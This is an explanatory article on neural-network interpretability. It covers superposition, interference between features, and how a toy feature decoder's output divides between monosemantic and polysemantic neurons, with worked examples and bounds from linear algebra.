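# Splitting a neural network's computation between single-feature neurons and shared neurons

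## Features, neurons and interference

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z) for a total z, so positive totals pass unchanged and negative ones become zero. A ReLU neuron with a negative bias therefore stays at zero until its weighted input exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, but it doesn't record what each neuron has come to respond to.

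Interpretability research has had some success explaining image classifiers one neuron at a time. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons that detect curves in the network InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines of one orientation, and when the experimenter rotates the image, it gradually stops firing while the detector for the next orientation starts. The same network also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite that neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so no subtle common property explains its behaviour.

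A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Polysemantic neurons make a network much harder to analyze. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five features feeds another neuron with five features, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

A feature is a property of the input with its own numerical value, such as how strongly a curve is present or whether a text is in French. A stricter definition is hard to give. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would include an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes any that a network finds before humans do. The paper uses the third,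 a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though it describes this definition as slightly circular. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) also treats the concept as somewhat fuzzy, but notes that if the inputs are independent random variables that do not interact in the process that generates the data, one can confidently call a neuron that combines them polysemantic.

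Most features researchers have in mind are sparse, meaning they are zero on most inputs. For example, few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King, and few patches of a photograph contain a dog's head.

### Superposition and interference

The activations of a layer with d neurons are d numbers, so one can picture them as a point in d-dimensional space. In the picture that Elhage and colleagues adopt, each feature has a direction in that space, and the point is the sum of the directions of all active features, each scaled by its feature's value:

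h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_N w_N

Here f_i is the value of feature i and w_i is its direction. If the number of features N is no larger than the number of dimensions d, all the directions can be at right angles to one another. If N is larger than d, some directions must overlap. Representing more features than dimensions with overlapping directions is called superposition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally by two conditions. Every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and some decoder must recover each feature's value to within a chosen tolerance. The second condition matters because it is easy to make features overlap, but the representation is useless if their values can't be recovered.

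Suppose a later layer reads feature i by taking the inner product of h with some readout direction v_i. The reading comes apart into two pieces:

reading = ⟨v_i, w_i⟩ f_i + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨v_i, w_j⟩ f_j

The first term is the signal, and its coefficient ⟨v_i, w_i⟩ is the gain, which measures how strongly the reading responds to its own feature. The sum is the interference, or cross-talk, from other active features. The size of the interference means little on its own, because doubling v_i doubles both the interference and the gain. When features outnumber dimensions and can take any combination of values, a linear reading cannot eliminate interference, but we can calculate a lower bound on it.

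A ReLU can remove interference when only one feature is active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three features whose directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If one feature is active with value t, its own reading is t and the other two readings are −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the values of all three features are recovered exactly from two dimensions. If all three are active with equal values, however, their directions cancel and h is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

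*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same geometry with colours, using the three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red (1/3 red, nothing else) then lands on the same point of the plane as a salmon made of full red with 2/3 green and 2/3 blue. If colours that mix all three components are excluded, each point in the plane corresponds to only one colour, but salmon and white are lost. In a network, sparsity plays this role by making it rare for too many features to be active at once, which is when inputs collide.

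Interference can also be positive, in which case the ReLU alone lets it through. A small negative bias pushes weak positive readings below zero, where the ReLU removes them, but it subtracts the same amount from the readings of active features. The bias therefore removes some noise but makes the signal less accurate, and much of what individual neurons do in small networks depends on how large a bias is worth that loss of accuracy.

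### Why researchers use toy models

Researchers cannot compute any of the quantities above for InceptionV1 or for a language model, because nobody knows which features those networks represent or what values the features take on each input. A researcher who finds a neuron that fires for cats and cars has to guess whether those are two features, one feature under an unfamiliar description, or part of something larger. Without knowing a feature's true value, the researcher also cannot measure how far the network's estimate is from it.

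Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the features. Their toy models are small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data in which every input coordinate is a feature. Each coordinate is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network must compress the coordinates into a smaller number of dimensions and then reconstruct them. Because the experimenter generates the features, they can measure signal recovery (how closely the output for a feature follows its true value) by subtracting one value from the other. They can also switch on one feature alone and record which neurons respond, or switch on all the others and measure what leaks into the output for the one that is off.

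In the first experiments, superposition appeared as features became sparser. With only two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, a network trained on dense data kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

These networks had no nonlinearity in the compressed layer, so that layer had no neurons in the full sense. In a variant with five ReLU neurons in that layer and ten features to represent, both single-feature and shared neurons appeared. When features were active at least half the time, five of them each had their own neuron. When they were active 15% of the time, two neurons were monosemantic and the other three jointly encoded five features. Between 5% and 8%, all five neurons were polysemantic. Each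 result is the best of 1,000 training runs. One weakness Elhage and colleagues note is that the task does not require the hidden ReLU, and a network with a hidden bias shifts its neurons into the range where they behave linearly. They went on to a task that does need the nonlinearity, computing absolute values. They also thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Most toy models assume that features are independent, and interference between independent sparse features is noise. This assumption is especially doubtful because real features often occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia, so the features were known but had realistic correlations. "December" helped the networks reconstruct "Christmas", so the interference carried information. The networks relied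 on such correlations most when the compressed layer was very narrow or when training penalised large weights. The calculations that follow assume independent features.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example of superposition can be worked out by hand. A network has one dimension in which to store two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Elhage and colleagues introduced the arrangement, and Shi and colleagues give this binary version.

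One option is to store f₁ exactly and report 0 for f₂. The squared error is then 1 whenever f₂ is active, so the average error is p.

The other option is to store both features in one number, h = f₁ − f₂, so that f₁ raises h and f₂ lowers it. A ReLU readout estimates f₁ as max(0, h) and f₂ as max(0, −h).

| f₁, f₂ | Probability | Stored h | Estimates | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
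| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The reader fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and it misses both. The average error is therefore 2p². For p = 0.01, that is 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for dropping a feature. Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below 1/2.

That comparison slightly overstates the error of the first option. Shi and colleagues note that a network that drops f₂ does better to output the mean of f₂, which is p, than 0. The error then falls to p(1 − p), or 0.0099 in the example, and the break-even point moves down to p = 1/3. For sparse features the conclusion hardly changes, since sharing still cuts the error by a factor of about fifty.

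Sharing a neuron this way depends on the ReLU. A linear reader's estimates for h = −1, 0 and 1 must lie on a straight line, but the correct values of f₁ in the first three rows of the table are 0, 0 and 1. The variance of f₁ is p(1 − p), the variance of h is twice that, and their covariance is p(1 − p), so their squared correlation is exactly 1/2. The best linear reader therefore explains half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are. Its total error over the two features is p(1 − p), the same as dropping one of them and reporting its mean, so sharing gains nothing with a linear reader. The ReLU reader explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, about 99% at p = 0.01.

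Testing the network with a linear probe, a straight-line fit from activations to a feature, would give a score of 1/2 here on a feature that the network can recover almost perfectly.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

When a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, as Shi and colleagues show with a simple example. If two neurons store one feature each and both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, the first neuron holds (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second holds (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Both neurons are now polysemantic, because the feature directions no longer line up with the neuron axes. The directions are still at right angles, though, so the features don't interfere, and adding the two activations and dividing by √2 returns f₁ with no contribution from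 f₂.

Whether the neuron axes have any special meaning depends on the layer. In a purely linear layer, one can rotate the activations, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and have the same network. A ReLU prevents this in general because it acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. But Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which features sometimes shared a neuron even though the networks were wide enough to give every feature its own direction. Random starting weights had placed the features on the same neuron, and training that favoured sparse activations kept them there.

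The distinction matters for the networks trained in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022). In the main task, the feature decoder, a fixed random projection compresses 512 sparse features into 64 numbers, and the network must recover all 512 values. The features therefore overlap heavily before they reach the first neuron. But the experimenters could choose the number of neurons freely, and many runs used 1,024, enough for two per feature. A shortage of neurons cannot explain any polysemantic neurons that remain in those networks. Monosemantic neurons are also subject to interference. Such a neuron may not respond to any other feature presented alone, but still fire wrongly when several of them are active together, because their small contributions add up.

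Jermyn and colleagues found both kinds of neuron in the same trained networks and analysed what each kind did. Because every feature in their set-up is known, we can ask how much of the output for a given feature comes through neurons that serve it alone, how much comes through neurons it shares with others, and what each part contributes to recovering the feature's value. This is more exact than asking whether a network as a whole is monosemantic.

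## How a network's output is split between monosemantic and polysemantic neurons

The feature decoder that Jermyn and colleagues trained turns a list f of N feature values into N estimates in three steps:

x = P f

h = ReLU(L₁x + b)

y = L₂h

Here P is the fixed random projection from N feature values to d numbers, L₁ and b hold the weights and biases of the k neurons, and L₂ holds the weights from the neurons to the outputs. The target for output y_i is the value f_i, and training adjusts everything except P.

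P and L₁ are both linear, so they act as a single matrix L₁P that leads straight from features to neurons. Let a_ni be its entry for feature i and neuron n, and let c_in be the entry of L₂ that leads from neuron n to output i. We can call these the neuron's input weight and output weight for feature i. The network then becomes

h_n = ReLU(Σ_j a_nj f_j + b_n)

y_i = Σ_n c_in h_n

No nonlinear step follows the neurons, which means that y_i is a plain sum with one term per neuron, and one can group the terms of a sum in any way. If M is the set of monosemantic neurons and S the set of polysemantic ones, then

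y_i = Σ_{n in M} c_in h_n + Σ_{n in S} c_in h_n

The left-hand sum is the monosemantic part of the output and the right-hand sum is the polysemantic part. They add up to y_i exactly on every input, however many features are active. This would be true even if the neurons were sorted at random, so it is no evidence that the sorting is right. It does require every neuron to belong to one of the groups and the output to have no bias, since a constant added at the end would belong to neither part. Jermyn and colleagues gave their output layer no bias.

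M contains the monosemantic neurons for all features, not just feature i. If a neuron for another feature fires and has a nonzero output weight to output i, its contribution to that output is interference, even though it comes through the monosemantic part.

### Sorting the neurons

Jermyn and colleagues score each neuron by switching on the features one at a time at full strength. If F_j is the input with feature j at 1 and every other feature at 0, the score of neuron n is

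r_n = max_j h_n(F_j) / (δ + Σ_j h_n(F_j))

A neuron's score, r, is its response to its strongest feature divided by the sum of its responses to all features, plus a constant δ of 10⁻¹⁰ in the denominator to prevent division by zero. A neuron that responds to one feature scores 1, and a neuron that responds equally to four scores 1/4. Jermyn and colleagues generally count a neuron as monosemantic if r is above 0.999, which means its responses to all other features total at most about a thousandth of its strongest response. They describe the exact threshold as arbitrary, but in the 1,024-neuron model whose scores they plot, many neurons are in a sharp spike at 1, and moving the threshold slightly would not reclassify them.

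The score depends on the bias as well as the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron has input weights of 1 and 0.3 for two features and zero for the rest. With a bias of −0.4, its activations for the two features are 0.6 and 0, so r is 1. With the same weights and a bias of +0.1, they are 1.1 and 0.4, and r falls to 0.73. A high score therefore means that no other feature, presented alone, gets the neuron past its threshold, though the neuron may still have nonzero weights for other features.

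To produce their curves, Jermyn and colleagues used a much cruder rule, counting neurons with a positive bias as polysemantic and neurons with a negative bias as monosemantic. They say this separates the two only approximately. The rule works because of how the bias combines with small input weights. Random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/8, with either sign, so a neuron tuned to one feature tends to have small positive and negative input weights for nearly all the others. A moderate negative bias keeps most of those small inputs below the threshold. A neuron with a positive bias is already on before any feature arrives. Features with positive input weights raise its activation, and features with weakly negative ones leave it above zero, so it responds to most features and scores low.

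The sign rule needs no test inputs, which makes it convenient, but the two methods can disagree in three kinds of case.

Jermyn and colleagues found a band of neurons with biases close to zero, between the clearly monosemantic and the clearly polysemantic neurons. A tiny change in training could move one of these neurons to the other group. Their weights are also small, so they contribute little to the output. For instance, if a neuron's input and output weights for a feature are both 0.05, it adds only 0.0025 to the slope of that output, so it hardly matters which curve includes it. Jermyn and colleagues do not know what these neurons are for. Since a wide layer can hold many of them, a careful analysis would plot them as a third group and check that their total contribution stays near zero. When Jermyn and colleagues counted polysemantic neurons in networks with different input dimensions,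 they included only neurons with a bias above 0.05, which excludes those whose biases are barely positive.

Other neurons fall just below the cutoff on r. In one trained network, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The remaining four each had one neuron with a score between 0.9 and 0.999. A strict cutoff at 0.999 would count those four neurons as polysemantic, and the curves would then seem to show that shared neurons produce nearly all of the output for those features. Under the sign rule, the same neurons count as monosemantic if their biases are negative. The split for these features depends on which rule is used, so the rule has to be stated along with the curve.

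The third case is harmless because neurons that stay at zero add nothing to either part of the output. A neuron with a very large negative bias may never switch on for any single feature. Its score is then 0, which puts it with the polysemantic neurons, while its bias puts it with the monosemantic ones. Jermyn and colleagues found such neurons in the model they trained with the highest learning rate, and confirmed that they rarely activate even when several features are present.

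### Sweeping one feature

To see how much each part contributes to the output for feature i, one sets every other feature to zero, raises f_i from 0 to 1 in small steps, and runs the network at each step. The plot has four lines: the whole output y_i, its monosemantic part, its polysemantic part, and the diagonal y_i = f_i, which marks exact recovery.

With only feature i active at value t, neuron n contributes

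c_in ReLU(a_ni t + b_n)

and one can read the possible shapes off this expression. If the bias is negative and the input weight positive, the contribution is zero until t reaches −b_n/a_ni. There it has a kink, and beyond the kink it follows a straight line with slope c_in a_ni. If the bias and the input weight are both positive, the neuron is on throughout and its contribution is a straight line that starts from c_in b_n. If the bias is positive and the input weight negative, the activation falls as t rises and reaches zero at t = b_n/|a_ni|, provided that this value is below 1.

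Each neuron therefore supplies at most one kink. A feature with one monosemantic neuron can have one kink in its monosemantic part, and a feature with two can have two. Jermyn and colleagues observed this in their trained networks. A group of always-on neurons produces a straight line, however many neurons it contains.

The sweep also ensures that the monosemantic part of y_i comes only from feature i's own neurons, even though M contains other features' neurons. If a neuron serves another feature j, has a negative bias and does not respond to feature i at full strength, its total a_ni t + b_n is negative at t = 0 and at most zero at t = 1. The total changes linearly with t, so it cannot rise above zero in between, and the neuron stays inactive throughout the sweep.

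The sweep uses single-feature inputs, which are rare in training. With 512 features that are each active with probability 1/64, a sample has eight active features on average, and the chance that exactly one is active is 512 × (1/64) × (63/64)⁵¹¹, or about 0.26%. Training therefore fits the weights mostly to inputs with several active features, where a weak apparent signal for one feature may come entirely from others. A curve that runs below the diagonal on single-feature inputs may still give the lowest average error over the training inputs.

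### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a feature has one monosemantic neuron, which contributes 1.2 × ReLU(t − 0.4) to the output at feature value t, and the shared neurons together contribute 0.125t. The monosemantic part has a kink at 0.4, and the shared part is a straight line through zero.

| Feature value | Monosemantic part | Polysemantic part | Whole output | Shortfall from exact recovery |
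|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.0625 | 0.1825 | 0.3175 |
| 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.125 | 0.845 | 0.155 |

The polysemantic share of a feature's output depends on the feature's value. At 0.2, the monosemantic neuron is off and the polysemantic neurons supply all of the output, which is small. They supply 34% of it at 0.5 and 15% at 1.0. Calculating an average share requires choosing a distribution of feature values. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the mean monosemantic part is 0.216 and the mean polysemantic part is 0.0625, so the polysemantic share is 22%.

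The output's shortfall from the diagonal is largest at the kink, where it reaches 0.35. Below the kink, the output rises by only 0.125 per unit of input, so the shortfall grows. Above the kink, the two slopes add to 1.325, so the shortfall shrinks.

### When several features are active

The sum over neurons stays exact when many features are active, but there may be no definite answer to how much of an output each *feature* produced. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.4), where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts that two features add to its total. If one feature supplies 0.3 and the other is absent, the activation is 0. If both supply 0.3, it is 0.2. If we switch on the x₁ feature first, the activation rises only when we add the x₂ feature, so we credit the whole 0.2 to the x₂ feature. In the opposite order, we credit it to the x₁ feature. We could agree to divide the 0.2 equally,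 but this is a convention, and nothing in the network determines it.

The difficulty comes from the kink in the activation function. If the same neuron has a bias of +0.4, its activation is 0.4 with no input, 0.7 with either feature and 1.0 with both. Each feature adds 0.3 and the two together add 0.6, so their effects are additive. If a neuron stays on, its activation can be divided among features without ambiguity, apart from the constant from its bias. The polysemantic part comes mostly from neurons with positive biases, so it is much easier to divide among features than the monosemantic part, which comes from neurons that spend most of their time below their thresholds.

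Other active features also shift the kink that the sweep reveals. Suppose the monosemantic neuron in the worked example has an input weight of 1, a bias of −0.4 and an output weight of 1.2. If other features add 0.1 to its total, it switches on at 0.3 instead of 0.4. If they subtract 0.1, it switches on at 0.5. At a feature value of 0.4, the neuron contributes 0 in the sweep, but here it contributes 0.12 in the first case and 0 in the second, which averages to 0.06 if the two cases are equally common. So on realistic inputs, the average response starts to rise earlier than in the sweep and bends more gradually. Repeating the sweep with the other features drawn at random would show this averaged curve, and the spread around it would show the interference.

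### A part's contribution and the effect of removing it

In the feature decoder, deleting the polysemantic neurons lowers each output by exactly its polysemantic part. The squared error doesn't divide as simply, because it contains the product of the two parts. In the worked example, the mean squared error on the swept feature, averaged over feature values between 0 and 1, is 0.056. Removing the polysemantic part raises it by 0.035, and removing the monosemantic part raises it by 0.199. Removing both raises it by 0.277, which is more than the sum of the two increases. These figures exclude the other 511 outputs, where the same shared neurons may increase the error by adding to features that are absent. A part that makes up a small share of the output can therefore have a large effect on the error, and vice versa.

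If another nonlinear layer follows, even the output no longer splits into a separate contribution from each group of neurons. Suppose a later layer divides its input vector by the vector's length, and the two groups contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4) to that input. Their sum, (3, 4), has length 5, so the result is (0.6, 0.8). If the divisor is held at 5, the second group contributes nothing to the first coordinate. But removing that group reduces the length to 3, which raises the first coordinate from 0.6 to 1.

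Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, is such a step in language models. It subtracts the mean from a vector of activations and divides by the standard deviation, and in most models it comes just before the matrix that produces the output scores. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this matters for attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. For each head in GPT-2 Small, they computed its contribution to the score of the correct next token with the divisor held fixed, and the change in that score when they subtracted the head's output and let the divisor adjust. Over 1,000 stretches of text, the two numbers differed by 49% of the average size of the removal effect. They then fine-tuned the model so that a constant could replace the divisor, and the difference fell to zero.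 In a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm, the difference was 58%, so the extra training does not explain the drop.

Removing a component from an early layer creates a further problem, because later components then receive different input and contribute differently. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes cases in which later components partly make up for the loss, and discusses whether a component with a large direct effect and full compensation should count as important or irrelevant. The paper adds that the problem is milder if the aim is only to identify which components matter, because a few are so much more important than the rest that even a large underestimate of their importance seldom changes the list.

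Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is already present before anything is removed. In four language models that had to judge statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They gradually changed the signal in these neurons from its normal value through a neutral one to its opposite, and measured what later components contributed at each stage. Of the 81 later directions they examined, 68 changed in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. On this account, deleting the neurons removes the signal that the later components were opposing, so their opposition disappears too. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model, but the response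 levelled off beyond full reversal.

This work also shows that there are several ways to "remove" a component. Setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input leaves different amounts of signal in place and can give different results. The choice matters for shared neurons in particular, since a neuron with a positive bias rarely has an activation of zero.

### Reading the split from the weights

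The sweep requires running the network, but a quicker method uses only the weights. It multiplies each neuron's input weight for a feature by its output weight for the same feature. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines this product, a_ni c_in in the notation above, as the neuron's contribution to feature i. A large positive value indicates that the neuron plays a large part in computing that feature's output.

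Multiplying the input weight by the output weight removes an ambiguity. If you double all of a ReLU neuron's input weights and its bias and halve its output weights, the network still computes the same function. This leaves every product unchanged, whereas the size of a single weight means little on its own.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, plotted the products as a stacked bar chart, with one bar per feature and one colour per neuron. A bar has a single colour if one neuron handles the feature, and many thin bands if many neurons share it. A colour that appears in many bars belongs to a polysemantic neuron. The researchers found both kinds of bar in networks trained at different levels of sparsity. They also ran one-feature sweeps.

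The height of bar i is the sum of the products over all neurons, which is the slope that output i would have if every neuron were on. In the worked example, the monosemantic neuron gives a block of 1.2 and the shared neurons give bands that add up to 0.125, so the bar is 1.325 high. The actual output at full strength is 0.845, which is lower by the output weight times the bias (1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48), because the chart does not show biases. At a feature value of 0.2 the bar is even more misleading, because the neuron that gives the 1.2 block is off. The chart suits the networks of Bhagat and colleagues better, since they have no biases and mostly non-negative input weights. For a positive input, the height of a bar in those networks is close to the slope that the sweep measures.

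Some products don't correspond to anything the network does. Suppose a neuron without a bias has an input weight of −0.5 and an output weight of −0.4 for the same feature. Their product is +0.2, which adds a sizable band to the bar, but a positive value of the feature makes the neuron's total input negative, so the neuron contributes nothing. The unused neurons with large negative biases can leave similar bands. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* mentions that the products can also include interference terms from the computations of other features.

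In a trained language model, a large weight can have very little effect on the output. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer model in which the direct connection between any input and any output is a known product of matrices. For the token "IN", the largest such weight raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight's typical effect on the model's predictions is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from the same token, because other paths outweigh it. In another case, the largest positive input weights to a feature that fires on line breaks come from positions in the text. Although these weights suggest that the feature tracks position, position also reaches it through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount that acts as a bias. The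 researchers therefore judge each weight by its estimated effect on the model's predictions over real text, and by how the loss changes when they remove it.

In networks with several layers, the product also leaves out routes on which a neuron in one layer feeds a neuron in the next. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) applies the same product to small networks with two and three layers of neurons by listing the neurons of all layers side by side. Each product then covers only the direct route from a feature to a neuron and from that neuron to the output.

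The products in one bar also don't measure leakage into other outputs, which requires the full matrix of connections from every feature to every output. Jermyn and colleagues computed this matrix for the shared neurons alone, by multiplying P by the rows of L₁ that lead into positive-bias neurons and then by the columns of L₂ that lead out of them. The diagonal of this N × N matrix contains the heights of the polysemantic bands, and the other entries show how much each feature adds to the other features' outputs. Like the stacked chart, the matrix describes the network correctly only while the neurons are on. The shared neurons' positive biases mostly keep them on, and the constant that these biases would add to each output nearly cancels in the sum over neurons. The same matrix would describe the monosemantic neurons poorly because they are off on most inputs.

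## Theory: the least possible interference and the best estimate of a feature

Any linear reading has a matrix M that is a simpler counterpart of the one Jermyn and colleagues computed for the shared neurons. The entry M_ij = ⟨v_i, w_j⟩ is the weight of feature j in the reading of feature i. The diagonal entries are the gains, and the other entries in row i are the interference weights. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the variance of the interference is proportional to the sum of the squares of those weights.

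### Dividing interference by gain

Gain and interference both scale with the readout, so small interference weights can be misleading. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives an example with three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. If you read each feature along its own direction, every gain is 1 and every interference weight is −1/2. Shrinking the first readout to a tenth of its length and the other two to a twentieth reduces the largest interference weight from 1/2 to 1/20 in size. But the gains also fall, to 1/10 and 1/20, so every interference weight is still half the size of the gain in its row. A later layer that needs the feature's value has to scale the reading back up, which scales up the interference too.

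The quantity to compare is therefore the interference relative to the gain:

q_i = Σ_{j≠i} M_ij² / M_ii²

For the three vectors, q_i is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, whatever the length of the readout. One weakness of q_i is that, as a total, it has the same value whether one other feature leaks in at full strength or a hundred leak in at a tenth of full strength. These two cases are very different for sparse features.

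### Squared error, explained variance and capacity

Jermyn and colleagues trained the feature decoder to minimise squared error, summed over the outputs. For one feature, this is the average of (f_i − y_i)², where y_i is the output. Squared error penalises a low gain, because a low gain makes the output too small. But the error is small for any rare feature, however badly the network recovers it. For example, if a feature is active with probability ε = 1/64 and its values are uniform between 0 and 1 when active, an output that is always zero has a mean squared error of ε/3, or about 0.0052.

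Shi and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the feature's variance, which gives the explained variance:

R² = 1 − E[(f_i − y_i)²] / Var(f_i)

Exact recovery scores 1, and an output fixed at the feature's mean scores 0. Scores can also be negative. Take a reading with a gain of 1 and q_i = 7, and suppose a bias removes any constant offset. Its error is seven times the feature's variance, so R² is −6, much worse than ignoring the input. Now multiply the same reading by 1/8. The loss of gain costs (7/8)² of the variance and the interference costs 7/64, which add up to 7/8, so R² rises to 1/8. The information in the reading hasn't changed. To compare linear readings fairly one should first give each its best scale, and at that scale

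R² = 1 / (1 + q_i)

R² also averages over all inputs. It doesn't distinguish a decoder that misses active features from one that reports inactive ones. Large values dominate it, so a decoder can lose every small value and still score well.

An older measure, capacity, comes from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, which defines it from the feature directions alone:

C_i = ⟨w_i, w_i⟩² / Σ_j ⟨w_i, w_j⟩²

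The sum in the denominator includes j = i. The paper describes C_i as the fraction of a dimension that feature i occupies. It lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all features add up to at most d. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions: rock, paper and scissors at 120 degrees in a plane, and heads and tails pointing opposite ways along the remaining axis. The first three have a capacity of 2/3 each and the other two have 1/2 each, so the total is 3. The paper also rewrites capacity as the squared length of w_i divided by a measure of how strongly all the features together load on the direction of w_i. Heads has a capacity of 1/2 because tails loads on the same axis just as strongly.

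The capacity paper used the measure to explain why training gives some features a dimension of their own and makes others share. In its toy model, which has quadratic neurons, training divides capacity so that a little more would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. Sharing reduces the loss only if the features' kurtosis (the fourth moment divided by the squared variance) exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that is active with probability 1/64 and uniform when active has a kurtosis above 100.

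A footnote in the same paper connects capacity to explained variance. C_i is the squared correlation between a feature's value and its reading along its own direction, so it equals 1/(1 + q_i) for the readout v_i = w_i. Capacity therefore describes only this linear reading. The two features stored as +1 and −1 in a single dimension each have capacity 1/2, the fraction of their variance that a linear reader explains, even though a ReLU reader recovers them almost perfectly when they are sparse.

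### The interference floor

When N exceeds d, the least interference that linear readings can have follows from the trace and rank of the matrix M. If every readout is scaled so that its gain is 1, the N diagonal entries of M are all 1, so its trace is N. Every entry is an inner product of two vectors in d dimensions, so the rank of M is at most d.

For a symmetric matrix, rank and trace together limit how small the entries can be. At most d eigenvalues are nonzero. They add up to the trace, N, and their squares add up to the sum of all squared entries. If d numbers have a fixed sum of N, the sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal N/d, and it is then N²/d. For a matrix that isn't symmetric, the same bound follows from its singular values. In either case

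Σ_{i,j} M_ij² ≥ N²/d

The diagonal contributes N to this sum, so the interference weights contribute at least N²/d − N = N(N − d)/d. There are N(N − 1) of them, and their mean square is therefore at least

(N − d) / (d(N − 1))

This is the interference floor. For three features in a plane it is 1/4, and vectors 120 degrees apart reach it because their interference weights all have size 1/2. For the feature decoder, with 512 features in 64 dimensions, the floor is 448/32,704, or 0.0137, so a typical interference weight is at least 0.117 of the gain. Each row has N − 1 interference weights, so the average of q_i is at least N − 1 times the floor, which equals N/d − 1, or 7 for this decoder.

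As N grows, the floor approaches 1/d. With 5,120 features in 64 dimensions, it would be 0.0154, only slightly higher than with 512, but the average q_i would be 79 instead of 7. Extra features increase interference through their number, so it matters a great deal how many are active at once.

Shi and colleagues give the matching limit on squared error. For independent, equally variable features, any linear reading leaves a total squared error of at least (N − d) times the variance of one feature. The average R² is therefore at most d/N, or 12.5% in the feature decoder, and making the features sparser does not raise this limit. These limits apply only to linear readings, because the rank argument fails once a nonlinear step follows.

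### Leverage

The floor limits the average over all pairs of features, but a code can favour some features at the expense of others. A feature's leverage measures its share of the d dimensions:

h_i = w_iᵀ (W Wᵀ)⁻¹ w_i

Here the columns of W are the feature directions, and they must span all d dimensions. Each feature's leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of the N features add up to d, so the average is d/N. In the feature decoder, the average is 1/8 of a dimension per feature.

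Borobia and colleagues show that leverage determines the least interference a feature can have in a given code. One looks for the readout v that has a gain of 1 on feature i and the smallest total squared response to all features, which is vᵀ W Wᵀ v. The answer is v = (W Wᵀ)⁻¹ w_i / h_i, and the total response is 1/h_i. Feature i itself accounts for 1 of this, which leaves

smallest q_i = 1/h_i − 1

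Putting this into R² = 1/(1 + q_i) gives R² = h_i. If the features are independent and equally variable, a feature's leverage is therefore the fraction of its variance that the best linear reader can explain. Capacity is the same fraction for the readout along the feature's own direction, so it cannot exceed leverage. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) also notes this bound.

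A code reaches the floor only if all its features have the same leverage. Uneven leverage raises the average interference because 1/h_i rises steeply when h_i is small. Suppose half the 512 features had a leverage of 3/16 and the other half 1/16. The average leverage would still be 1/8, but q_i would be 4.3 for the first half and 15 for the second, so its mean would be 9.7 instead of 7.

The average can stay close to the floor even when one feature fares much worse than the rest. If one of the 512 had a leverage of 0.01 and the rest shared the remainder equally, its q_i would be 99, about fourteen times the typical value, but the mean would be only 2.4% above the floor. Comparing leverages also requires a convention for the length of w_i, because shortening w_i lowers h_i even if its direction stays the same. Borobia and colleagues scale all directions to unit length before measuring anything.

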